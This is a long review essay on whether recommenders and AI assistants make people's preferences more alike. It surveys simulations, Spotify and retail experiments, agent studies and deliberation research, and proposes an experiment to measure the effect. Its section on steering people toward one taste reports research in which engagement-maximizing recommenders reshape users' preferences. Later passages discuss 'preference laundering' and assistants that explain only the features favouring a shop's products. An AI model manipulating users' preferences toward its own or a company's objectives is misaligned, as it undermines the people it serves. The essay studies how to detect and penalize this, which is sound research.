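*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated the loop with 100 users. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user picked one item she hadn't picked before. Users had fixed tastes and knew almost exactly how much they would enjoy each item, but they favoured items near the top of the list. A user would pick the item ranked tenth over the one ranked first only if she expected to enjoy it more than six times as much.

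The researchers compared recommenders that ranked items by overall popularity, by how well their attributes matched the user's profile, or by what the user's friends had chosen. Another recommender used matrix factorization, which infers a few hidden dimensions of taste from all users' choices. For comparison, the researchers included a random ranking and an ideal one based on each person's true enjoyment. In one version of the simulation, the systems trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for another 50. In the other, they first trained after 10 steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90.

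To measure how alike users' behaviour became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender. They then calculated each pair's Jaccard index, the number of items both users had chosen divided by the number that at least one of them had chosen. If two users each chose ten items and had four in common, they chose 16 different items between them, so their index is 4/16, or 0.25. Because people with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, the researchers subtracted the index the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations, leaving only the overlap beyond what served them best.

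After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, it rose above the ideal for every system except the random one and kept rising, with no matching gain in enjoyment. The same happened when the researchers paired users at random, and the effect was largest for popularity rankings and smallest for attribute matching. Users who lost the most enjoyment compared with the ideal tended to overlap most with their nearest neighbour.

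The simulation held people's underlying preferences fixed, so it shows only their behaviour becoming more alike. Its baseline is ideal recommendations, which no real company can offer. People who browse without any help might also fall short of that ideal, perhaps by all picking whatever is best known.

### Is the loop to blame?

Krauth and colleagues separated the effect of the feedback loop from the effect of the recommender. They compared a matrix factorization system that learned from ratings of its own recommendations with one that learned from ratings of randomly selected items. Both recommended items they predicted people would like, so any difference between them came from the feedback.

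In a simulated environment based on real film ratings, feedback made people's recommendations overlap more. But in a reconstruction of the environment that Chaney and colleagues had used, recommendations overlapped less with feedback than when the system learned from random items. Krauth and colleagues conclude that a recommender's built-in assumptions and the amount of data it has can matter more than feedback. Matrix factorization, for instance, describes everyone's taste with a limited set of dimensions, so it would lose some differences between people even with unbiased data.

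They also propose a correction, causal adjustment for feedback loops, whose main step gives more weight to ratings of items the system was unlikely to show. Suppose the recommender shows drama 90 percent of the time and science fiction 10 percent. Each science fiction rating then counts nine times as much as a drama rating, which approximates what the system would have learned by showing both equally often. Further terms handle items the system can't show to the same person twice. The method works only if every item has some chance of appearing at some point, because a film the system never shows has no ratings to reweight.

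The correction made predictions more accurate in both environments. It reduced overlap in the film environment, where feedback had increased it, but raised overlap in the other. So a developer who removes the bias from a loop will get better estimates of what people like, but not necessarily more variety.

Recommendation loops can also make what people converge on partly a matter of chance. Burghardt and Lerman (2021), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, ran simulations with 4,000 users and 200 items. When the system always recommended what it expected each user to choose, the same item could be very popular in one run and unpopular in the next. Mixing in some random recommendations made popularity more stable and the system's predictions more accurate. If real systems behave like this, a million stays at one hotel are weaker evidence of travellers' tastes than a million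 independent choices would be.

### Experiments on a retailer and on Spotify

Field experiments avoid the assumptions of a simulation, and two large ones found opposite patterns. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) analysed an experiment with 1.1 million customers of a North American online retailer. Some customers saw "people who bought this also bought" recommendations, and others saw none. The recommendations concentrated sales on fewer products, even though individual customers' purchases could become more varied. Customers explored new products, but similar customers explored the same ones. Sales of niche products rose, but their market share fell because sales of popular products rose more.

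Hosanagar and Daniel Fleder described this pattern in a 2009 paper, *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. The same thing happened to Ana, the museum-goer, and Ben, the beach-goer. Each began taking more varied holidays, but their holidays became identical to each other's.

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found the reverse on Spotify. Their experiment covered 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks, everyone had a shelf of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For some, a neural network picked the podcasts using their music history and demographic information. The others got the podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country.

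Personalization increased podcast streams by 29 percent. Among people who streamed anything, each person listened to a narrower range of categories, but listeners differed more from one another in what they played.

| | Lee and Hosanagar | Holtz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people chose | Products from a retailer | Podcasts |
| Baseline | No recommendations | Popular podcasts for the person's demographic group |
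| Variety of one person's choices | About the same or higher | 11.5% lower |
| Variety across people | Lower | 6.0% higher |

Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in algorithms, settings and measures explain the contrast. The retail study measured how evenly sales were distributed across products, while the main Spotify results concern categories. This difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, because Holtz and colleagues also measured how evenly streams were distributed across podcasts and again found more variety with personalization.

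The baselines probably matter more. Without personalization, Spotify users in the same demographic group would have seen an identical list, so personal lists could easily make those users differ. The retailer's other customers saw no recommendations and found products in their own ways, so there was more variety for recommendations to reduce.

Personalization also raised the number of people who streamed a podcast by more than a third, so the two groups of listeners behind the Spotify percentages were not quite comparable. In a separate estimate for people who would have listened either way, personalization still narrowed their range.

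Recommenders can affect overall and individual variety differently. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a recommender based on recently viewed products that reduced the overall variety of sales but left the variety of each customer's purchases unchanged. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated recommendation loops using real data from the music service Last.fm and from Amazon. As people relied more on recommendations, each person's choices became much more varied on Last.fm but changed only slightly on Amazon.

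A sophisticated recommendation system may reduce variety only slightly. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that if Netflix recommended titles at random, engagement would fall by 16 percent and the overall variety of what people watch would barely increase. The estimates come from a model of Netflix viewers, which a randomized experiment helped to validate.

This evidence doesn't establish how a long-running loop affects real people. The Spotify experiment, for example, tested personalization without the loop, because Spotify based the recommendations on data gathered beforehand and didn't update them during the two weeks.

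### Steering people toward one taste

The recommenders discussed so far are designed only to predict what people like. A system that plans for long-term engagement can also increase it by changing what they like, as in the models of influenceable reward functions. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to forecast such changes before a company releases a new recommender.

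The researchers train a neural network on records of what earlier systems showed people and what those people chose. The network estimates a person's preferences at the next step, and a fixed rule similar to the Bradley–Terry formula converts those preferences into probabilities of choosing each item. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities fit the recorded choices. To test a new recommender, the researchers run it on a simulated user. After each recommendation, they draw the user's choice from the network's predicted probabilities and add it to the user's history before the next recommendation.

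The forecast needs a baseline, since people's tastes change anyway. Ideally, the baseline would be how someone's preferences would develop if she could consider all the available content for herself. Nobody has such data, so Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that picks at random, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. This only approximates having no influence, because a random selection from a catalogue of mostly thrillers will be mostly thrillers.

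They measure the distance between someone's preferences and the baseline by how much less she would have valued her choices under the baseline:

D = Σ E[V(x, u) − V(x, u*)]

Here x is the item she chooses at each step, u is what she prefers by then under the new recommender, and u* is what she would prefer under the baseline. V is the value of the item to her, E averages over possible outcomes, and Σ sums over the steps. Suppose an assistant has taught a traveller to like chain hotels, so a night in one is worth 8 points to her instead of the 3 it would have been worth without that influence. Each such night adds 5 to the distance.

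Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users whose preferences could lie anywhere on a circle. A short-sighted recommender was designed to please users at each step, while a long-horizon recommender used reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement. The long-horizon recommender shifted users' preferences away from their starting points and into one small region of the circle. The short-sighted recommender did this to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted toward a different region.

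The researchers then changed the long-horizon system's objective so that it also had to choose items users would have valued under both their initial and their natural preferences. This penalized the system for changing people's tastes to fit its recommendations. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, measured by three standards.

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
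|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system scored best when judged by the preferences it had created, but slightly below zero when judged by people's initial preferences. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines. It also reduced engagement by about 30 percent, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but that a company might not accept.

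These results came from training and scoring the systems with the users' true rules of behaviour. When the researchers used the learned network instead, they still ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one. But the network overestimated the unpenalized system's combined score, at 7.2 instead of the true 3.4. A company that relied on such a forecast could underestimate how far its recommender would move people.

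The simulation assumed that users change according to an economic theory in which people tend to adopt tastes they expect to be easy to satisfy. The researchers also made all users more predictable in the same two regions of the circle, which gave the system an incentive to move them there. If each user had been most predictable in a different place, the same incentive could have pushed them apart. The users also started close together, so the experiment doesn't show a varied population becoming uniform.

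The penalty compares each person with her own baselines, not with other people, so it does not protect variety itself. If people's tastes would have converged naturally, the part based on natural preferences would not discourage that convergence, though the part based on initial preferences would. The penalty would also discourage a recommender from making people's tastes more varied than they were under either baseline.

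### When an agent makes the choice

An AI agent may book a hotel itself, whereas a recommender leaves that step to the person. In two studies reported in the 2026 version of their paper, Matz and colleagues compared the choices of such agents with people's own. They measured how unpopular the chosen items were, which they call distinctiveness, and how varied each person's set of choices was.

The first study used Facebook data from 1,000 Americans, collected between 2007 and 2012. The researchers arranged 100 pages that each person followed into 50 pairs and had GPT-4o choose one page from each pair. The generic agent was given no information about the person, while the personalized agent was given the person's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their status updates. The baseline was a random pick from each pair.

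Both agents favoured slightly more popular pages than the baseline, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalized one. The person already followed both pages in every pair, so neither agent could pick a page far from her tastes. The personalized agent narrowed the range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic agent.

In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. GPT-5-mini then made the same number of choices from the same catalogues. The personalized version had a 20-line summary of the person's past messages to ChatGPT. This table gives the differences, in standard deviations, between the model's choices and people's own.

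| Measure | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Spread across genres | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| Psychological diversity | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent chose items that were far more popular than those people chose, but from a wider range. The personalized agent chose items that were less popular than those people chose, but from a narrower range. The study's name for the last measure is misleading, because the measure compares the meanings of the items' descriptions and involves no psychological test.

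In June 2026, CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* quoted Matz as saying that AI "homogenizes decisions". That fits the generic agent well, but the personalized agent in the second study moved people's choices away from popular options.

Distinctiveness in this sense also doesn't measure how much choices differ between people, since an agent that recommended the same obscure film to everyone would score highly. The generic agent probably made people's choices more alike than its score suggests, because it had no information to tell people apart and would tend to give everyone a similar list. The personalized agent's high score is harder to interpret, because people with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from an agent that worked from the summary. The agent may have added variety that had little to do with who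 wanted it.

Agents that knew which items a person had actually picked did better at this, at least when they chose everything at once. When they chose one item at a time, the researchers added each pick to the record of the person's taste before the next choice, which created a small feedback loop. People's choices covered the genres somewhat less evenly than a random selection would. The agents' shortfall was about the same as people's when they chose everything together, and nearly five times as large when they chose one by one.

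The loop may not be the main reason the agent's range narrowed, because the generic agent's range also shrank sharply when it chose one item at a time, even though it had no record of its earlier picks to learn from. The agent in the loop chose items that were less popular than those it picked when choosing everything at once. Its choices for each person became more repetitive without moving toward what most people like.

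Matz and colleagues also tested a setup closer to an ordinary recommender, in which ChatGPT sorted the catalogue before people made their own choices. Some people saw it sorted by general appeal, some by their personal profile, and the rest in random order. The order made almost no difference to what people chose. The only reliable effect was that the items people chose were slightly more popular with the personal order than with the random one.

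This result differs greatly from the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, in which position on the list had a very strong influence. But people in this experiment could look through all 150 items and had to pick at least ten. The order could matter much more on a service with a million items, where someone wants one film for tonight. The comparison still suggests that people keep more of their own taste when AI sorts the options than when it makes the choice.

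### Do people come to want what they are given?

The participants in that study never received the agents' selections, so the study shows that delegating choices can make those choices more alike, but it can't show that anyone's preferences changed. The outcome of a recommendation loop depends heavily on whether people adopt what the system chooses for them.

The model of personalized defaults can illustrate this. Suppose an assistant always suggests the point halfway between the average and the person's last choice, and people move 40 percent of the way toward it. In one case, people keep their original preferences throughout. In the other, each choice becomes their new preference.

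| Round | Variance left if preferences stay fixed | Variance left if people adopt each choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 58% | 41% |
| 3 | 57% | 26% |
| 5 | 56% | 11% |

With fixed preferences, most of the narrowing happens in the first round, because people's own tastes limit further narrowing. With adoption, each round starts from a narrower set of preferences, and most of the variety soon disappears.

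Some field evidence suggests that recommendations affect what people look for elsewhere. During the Spotify experiment, people with personalized suggestions also streamed 10 percent more podcasts from other parts of the app, and covered a slightly narrower range of categories there. Those streams did not clearly vary more from person to person. Holtz and colleagues also cite a news site experiment in which personalization narrowed what each reader read, including in sections the site had not personalized.

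The effects on Spotify didn't seem to last. Holtz and colleagues followed the same people for another two and a half months, and the differences between the groups shrank quickly or disappeared. They conclude that brief exposure doesn't change long-term listening. They also cite observational research consistent with this, in which Spotify users who diversified their listening over time did so by moving away from the algorithm's suggestions.

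However, the follow-up couldn't cleanly test whether new tastes persist, because Spotify removed the shelf for a while after the experiment and then gave the personalized version to everyone in late May, including people who had seen the popular podcasts. The groups would probably have become more similar from then on even if the first two weeks had changed some people's tastes. The exposure was also slight, because the shelf disappeared as soon as someone streamed or followed a podcast. Someone whose agent picks her films, books and hotels for a year would have much more opportunity to get used to its choices.

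## Convergence through learning and convergence through influence

If an agent picks someone's films for a year, her taste may improve, or it may only become more like the agent's. The argument against homogenization assumes that the differences people lose were worth keeping. Whether they were depends partly on how people lost them.

Suppose ten people who know nothing about bicycle locks are about to buy one. Six want a cheap cable lock and four want a heavier one. An assistant tells them that a thief can cut the cable in seconds, and all ten now want the heavier lock. Ten other people start out split the same way, but they see an order page with the heavier lock already ticked, and all ten leave it ticked. The answers converge by the same amount in both groups, so a measure of spread can't distinguish the two.

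A change of circumstances would distinguish the two groups. If the warning turned out to be false, the informed buyers would have a reason to go back to the cable lock. If the page ticked the cable lock instead, the other ten would probably buy that. Real cases are rarely so clear, because some people take a tick as advice, and an assistant that warns about cutting may not mention that the heavier lock weighs two kilograms.

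### When is a changed preference acceptable?

Researchers have no agreed way to separate such cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that current frameworks can't reliably make this distinction for AI agents. Several tests look reasonable, but all have counterexamples.

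One test is to tell people what changed their minds and ask whether they approve. The informed lock buyers presumably would. But the influence may also have changed how people judge it. Bob, whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist, would approve of his conversion. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes an ethical framework for humanlike AI, similarly describes users who gradually hand over their judgment to a system and are entirely satisfied, and concludes that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy.

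Asking people beforehand would partly avoid this problem. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) stresses that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. A traveller might want an assistant to talk her into trying new food but not to wear her down with reminders. However, she can't say much in advance about kinds of influence she has never experienced.

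Another test is whether the new preference rests on reasons relevant to the choice. This rules out keeping the tick from inertia, but not a preference created by a salesman who gives every buyer three true and relevant facts, all in favour of the lock with the highest profit margin. The test is also too strict for matters of taste. The two travellers who came to love Kyoto's gardens after a week of comparing them may have no reasons to give, and nothing seems wrong with their new taste.

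A good preference responds to good evidence and ignores the position of the tick, so anyone applying this standard has to decide which evidence is good. Whether a preference survives contrary information is an unreliable test. Someone who merely went along with the tick may well drop the heavier lock when she hears what it weighs, but an informed buyer should also drop it if she learns that it opens with a ballpoint pen. And a conspiracy theorist's views can survive any amount of contrary information.

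Available alternatives are neither sufficient nor necessary for convergence to count as learning. Everyone who kept the tick was influenced by it, even though they could have removed it with one click. And if the shop stops selling cable locks after the warning, the informed buyers' preference is as sound as before.

Combining conditions helps. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, suggests that influence may be acceptable if it is open, helps people pursue their own goals and lets them knowingly refuse it. The ticked page could meet all three conditions if the heavier lock suits the buyers and a note explains the tick. But transparency may not achieve much, since people's attitudes still shifted when they were warned about biased writing suggestions. It is also hard to judge whether influence serves someone's goals while she is still forming them.

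Checking that people's preferences are consistent cannot replace these tests, because people who always follow the tick could still rank every lock consistently. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that expected utility theory, the standard formal account of rational choice, does not explain when preferences are acceptable.

### What people must learn before they can choose

An assistant that avoided all influence would leave the six novices with the cable lock. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that assistants should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. Its example is a shopper for hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects where she can walk safely. The GATE experiments helped people express preferences they had not mentioned, but this shopper has no preference about lug depth to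 express.

Saracay and colleagues' model of such users, COPREF, sorts a product's features by what a person needs before she can have a preference about them. She needs only a question for a "search" feature, such as price, examples for an "experience" feature, and an explanation for a "credence" feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell. The simulated user starts with preferences about only a few features and forms another whenever the assistant gives her what that feature requires.

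To check the model, the researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. People could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation, and everyone asked for help at least once. They stated a preference 85 percent of the time after examples and 75 percent of the time after an explanation. Anything they wrote counted as a preference, so some of these answers may have been non-attitudes.

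The researchers also built a benchmark, COSHOP, in which an assistant has up to five turns with a simulated shopper looking for clothes, a film or a book. The assistant then recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences she has formed by then. The pair succeeds if she picks the item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

None of the five models in the test, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded more than 56 percent of the time in any category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94 percent of the time when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but only 28 percent when it had to rely on conversation. On average, shoppers ended with at most 54 percent of the preferences they could have formed. No model volunteered a technical explanation, and GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already said.

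Newer models may teach better. Even with GPT-4.1 mini, the researchers raised the success rate from 36 to 46 percent with a crude fix, replacing the model's descriptions of items with complete ones.

These results suggest that an assistant can also homogenize preferences by teaching people too little about what they need. For example, two shoppers might ask for waterproof boots under $150, not yet knowing that one of them needs a wide fit and the other needs deep lugs. If the assistant stops before they find out, it may well recommend the same boots to both.

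COPREF can't reveal the opposite danger because, as in the travel benchmarks, the researchers fixed each simulated shopper's preferences in advance. When a shopper learns about lug depth, she always comes to want the depth of her target boots.

### Whoever teaches also selects

A real assistant has to choose what to explain, because a typical item of clothing in COSHOP has about 37 features that a shopper could care about, and few people would read 37 explanations. If a model explains the same three features to everyone, its users will all become discerning about those three. The lock buyers learned about cutting but not about weight, so someone who cycles up a steep hill every day may now want a lock that is too heavy for her.

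The choice of what to explain may also serve someone other than the user. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists advertisers, platform operators and model developers among those who can shape an agent's behaviour through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalization, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of its users' preferences through long use. A shop's assistant could do this by explaining only the features on which the shop's own brand does well. Shoppers might be grateful for these explanations, which would all be true.

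An assistant can leave more of the selection to its users. In *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, Yamamoto (2024) recruited 300 people in Japan to form opinions on subjects such as a carbon tax and ambulance charges, and analysed the results for 282. The participants used chatbots based on GPT-3.5, an early model. One version only answered questions. Another ended its first answer by hinting that certain people would be in favour and others against, without giving their reasons.

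People who saw the hint asked 4.3 questions per task instead of 3.6. Their written opinions covered 47 percent of the perspectives the researchers had listed for each subject, compared with 42 percent for people who used the plain chatbot. With four to six perspectives per subject, that is about one extra perspective for every four opinions.

The experiment is weaker evidence that hints work better than explanations. A version that summarized an opinion from each side showed no reliable gain over the plain chatbot, but the paper appears to give its average as 47.1 percent, almost the same as with hints. Another version offered clickable links to opinions on each side. People using it asked the most questions but typed only about two per task themselves, and their opinions did not cover reliably more perspectives than those of plain-chatbot users.

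People can become more alike as each of them considers more perspectives. If there are five arguments about a carbon tax and everyone mentions all five, their opinions all cover the same arguments. Yamamoto counted perspectives but did not compare people's conclusions.

### What happens when people deliberate

Political scientists have long studied a similar mixture of learning and influence. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people read balanced briefing material, discuss an issue in small groups and question experts. They answer the same questionnaire before and after, and the organizers don't ask them to reach agreement. If discussion worked mainly through people's wish to fit in, groups should regularly converge. In 21 such polls, opinions within a group became more alike in about 60 percent of cases. The average change in the spread of opinions was tiny, although many people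 changed their minds.

Some of this convergence may not be caused by discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared people who deliberated in two large online polls, one about the metaverse and one about generative AI, with randomly assigned controls who only answered the questionnaires. The controls also converged, with variance falling by about 6 or 7 percent on a typical question. Among people who deliberated, it fell by 4 percent in the first poll and 9 percent in the second. In the first poll, variance rose on 39 percent of questions for those who deliberated and on 3 percent for the controls.

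The researchers also examined whether people kept their order, from most opposed to most in favour. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward one suggestion, the order doesn't change. Kendall's τ measures this as the share of all pairs of people who kept their order minus the share who swapped places. In the first poll, its typical value was 0.25 for people who deliberated and 0.30 for the controls, so about 62 and 65 percent of pairs kept their order. The difference is small but appeared on 69 of 71 questions.

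Goyal and colleagues suggest that such reshuffling may reflect reconsideration, whereas conformity would leave the order intact. But if members of each group conformed to their own group's discussion, people in different groups could still change places in the overall order. In a third poll, groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal moved further toward it, and so did members who hadn't spoken about it. The association was stronger when speakers backed their views with examples or anecdotes, which suggests that reasons mattered. An assistant that gives all its users the same arguments would in effect put them in a single group, and the differences between groups would disappear.

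Discussion can also organize disagreement without reducing it. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from a time when wind power was expensive. People learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and natural gas is in between. Someone who cares most about the environment then ranks wind first, gas second and coal third, and someone who cares most about cost ranks them in reverse. Both rankings are single-peaked on the scale from coal to wind, meaning that each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it. Ranking coal first, wind second and gas third is not single-peaked, because gas is closer to coal than wind is.

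Across 13 issues from nine deliberative polls, the share of people whose rankings fitted a common scale rose by an average of 10 percentage points. Agreement on the best option rose on only four issues, and the chance that two people had the same favourite fell by about 5 points on average. The share fitting a common scale rose by 15 points among people who knew more at the end and by 5 points among those who knew less. List and colleagues infer that learning was at least partly responsible, and that people weren't just copying the rankings of politicians they identify with.

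A shared scale still removes some variety, even if people's favourites remain as varied. There are six ways to rank three options without ties, and a shared scale allows only four. Someone who ranked coal first, wind second and gas last may have been confused about the costs, or she may have wanted to avoid imported gas, a concern that a scale from cheap to clean leaves out. A travel assistant that describes every hotel as a trade-off between price and comfort could help people compare hotels but make them forget that they wanted a bathhouse.

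### An AI that drafts common ground

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, unlike a deliberative poll, aims for agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it in Britain with groups of about five people. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions in a simulated election to choose which statements to show the group. Members rank those statements, criticize the winner in private and rank a revised set.

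Group agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, rose by about eight points. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge, so a draft of a common position seems to have caused the convergence. The draft may not need to come from an AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when groups preferred a human mediator's statement.

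This is less clearly a case of learning than the warning about locks. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. Participants do see one another's reasons in the statements. Minorities made up 29 percent of a group on average but had about 36 percent of the weight in the revised statements. Even so, opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

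Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements caused the movement, since groups that saw more statements leaning one way were not reliably more likely to move that way. The surveys came immediately before and after the discussions, so the new agreement may not have lasted.

The researchers also had 200 people, representative of the UK population, discuss the same nine questions in separate groups. Groups tended to move in the same direction on five questions, though the evidence was weaker for the last three in the table. The chance that two people differ is calculated from the published percentages and counts everyone who didn't agree as disagreeing.

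| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after | Chance that two people differ, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | 48%, 38% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | 48%, 50% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | 49%, 49% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | 35%, 26% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% | 38%, 32% |

Agreement within groups rose overall, but people across the whole sample did not always become more alike. On asylum, support grew from a minority to about half, which left people slightly more evenly divided.

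Researchers disagree about whether a mediator should seek agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that common ground can also mean a clear account of what a group disagrees about. A mediator that aimed to produce such an account could be useful without changing anyone's opinion.

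### Does a person's earlier view deserve protection?

Some researchers think AI systems will shape preferences whatever their designers intend, so the important question is how. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats this shaping as something to govern, because any system that structures interaction affects what people notice and how they evaluate it. Its evidence includes a randomized study in which people lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less polarized and reported greater well-being. The platform had therefore partly shaped their earlier opinions, so preserving those opinions would not have been neutral.

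On this view, designers inevitably influence people and can choose only whether the information is accurate, whether people can object and who benefits. For example, an assistant that kept quiet would also have affected what the lock buyers bought. If people construct many preferences while answering, they may have no earlier preference to preserve.

A person's earlier view may deserve special standing because she held it when she asked for help, before the system had influenced her judgment. If the system is judged only by her later preferences, it has the same incentive to change them that Bob's recommender had to change his. But her earlier view can also be mistaken, as it was for the six novices who wanted the cable lock, or she might have outgrown it anyway, through what Carroll and colleagues call natural preference shifts.

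The disagreement is partly about whether the person already had a view. If someone has always hated early mornings, an assistant that tries to get her up at six should have to persuade her openly. But someone who has never heard of lug depth has no view about it to protect. When it is less clear whether people had a view, an assistant could ask what they want before it explains anything, then show them their earlier and later answers side by side. This would give their earlier view some weight without binding them to it.

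In both positions, the test of influence is its effect on each person separately, but a loss of variety can also harm people collectively, even if each person is better informed and happy with her new preference. If ten well-informed cyclists all buy the same lock, a thief who learns to open it can take all ten bicycles. *Constructive Alignment* cites evidence of a similar trade-off in creative work, where AI tools improved individuals' performance but made their work less diverse as a whole.

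## How to measure homogenization

We need to know how much variety the assistant removed before we can weigh that loss against what people gained. Most experiments so far have compared averages, so they give only indirect evidence about spread. An experiment designed to measure spread directly would need several groups, more than one round of answers and a real choice.

### An experiment with four groups

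Researchers could recruit people who want a weekend away and randomly assign each to one of four groups:

- The open-question group writes down what they want from the weekend, without AI.
- The AI-questions group answers an assistant's questions, but the assistant offers no drafts, examples or buttons.
- The usual-suggestions group gets the same questions, and the assistant also suggests answers as it normally would.
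- The random-suggestions group gets suggestions drawn at random from a plausible range, such as any starting time between seven and eleven.

Everyone then fills in the same short form, which asks for details such as the hour they want to start the day and the price they would pay for a room, so that all the answers are in the same units. A random half of each group also fills it in at the start of the session. At the end of the session, everyone picks a hotel from the same long list, and a lottery pays for some of them to stay at the one they picked. This real choice matters because stated priorities can be a poor guide to what people reward, as Chen and colleagues found with ratings of AI responses. A few weeks later, everyone answers the form's questions again on a plain page with no assistant.

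| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| AI questions and open question | Whether the questions alone narrow or widen the spread |
| Usual suggestions and AI questions | What the suggestions add |
| People who saw different random suggestions | How far a suggestion pulls answers toward itself |
| Usual and random suggestions | How much depends on people getting similar suggestions |
| People with and without a first answer | Whether answering first changes the result |
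| All groups, weeks later | Whether people's preferences have narrowed, or only their answers on the day |
| All groups' hotel choices | Whether any narrowing extends to behaviour |

Random suggestions are useful for measuring an AI's influence because they are unrelated to what a person already wanted. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants gave an opinion and then read an AI response that opposed it in half of the trials. Agreement with the AI rose from 50 to 65 percent. If nobody who already agreed with the AI switched away, it changed participants' opinions in about 30 percent of the trials where it opposed them.

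An assistant's recommendations can narrow or widen the spread of preferences, even if its persuasiveness stays the same. Suppose 70 of 100 travellers prefer inns, the rest prefer hotels, and the assistant persuades 30 percent of those who initially disagree with its recommendation. If it recommends inns to everyone, 79 end up preferring inns, and the chance that two random travellers disagree falls from 42 to 33 percent. If it recommends inns to a random half and hotels to the rest, 64 end up preferring inns, and the chance of disagreement rises to 46 percent.

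Researchers should record what the assistant suggests in each conversation, because a model's answer in isolation can be misleading. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. When the researchers put the decision directly to the chatbot, it gave the charity everything in 20 out of 20 attempts. But when it suggested an amount to participants in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested. Its suggestions also varied slightly more than theirs (standard deviations of £18.40 and £16.30). The same chatbot therefore gave different people different advice, although it suggested an amount in 64 percent of conversations, compared with only 33 percent for the human advisers.

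People in the open-question group may use AI anyway. If a third of them used an assistant that cuts variance by 20 percent, the experiment would show a drop of only about 14 percent. Supervising the sessions would help prevent this.

The researchers also need to count people who decline to answer. AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). In a group of 100, 60 people might have a view, with a variance of 1, and the other 40 might leave the question blank. If an assistant persuades those 40 to accept a suggestion equal to the average, the variance of the recorded answers falls to 0.6, even though the other 60 haven't changed their views. First answers would reveal this in the half of each group that gives them.

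### The closest existing experiments

No published experiment with language models appears to have combined all these parts. Conlon and Schwardmann came closest by randomly assigning people to decide with or without a chatbot and recording everyone's leaning beforehand. But because everyone stated a leaning, we can't tell whether stating it changed the result. The chatbot also mixed questions, facts and arguments. People made their final decisions straight after the chat, so we don't know whether any effect lasted.

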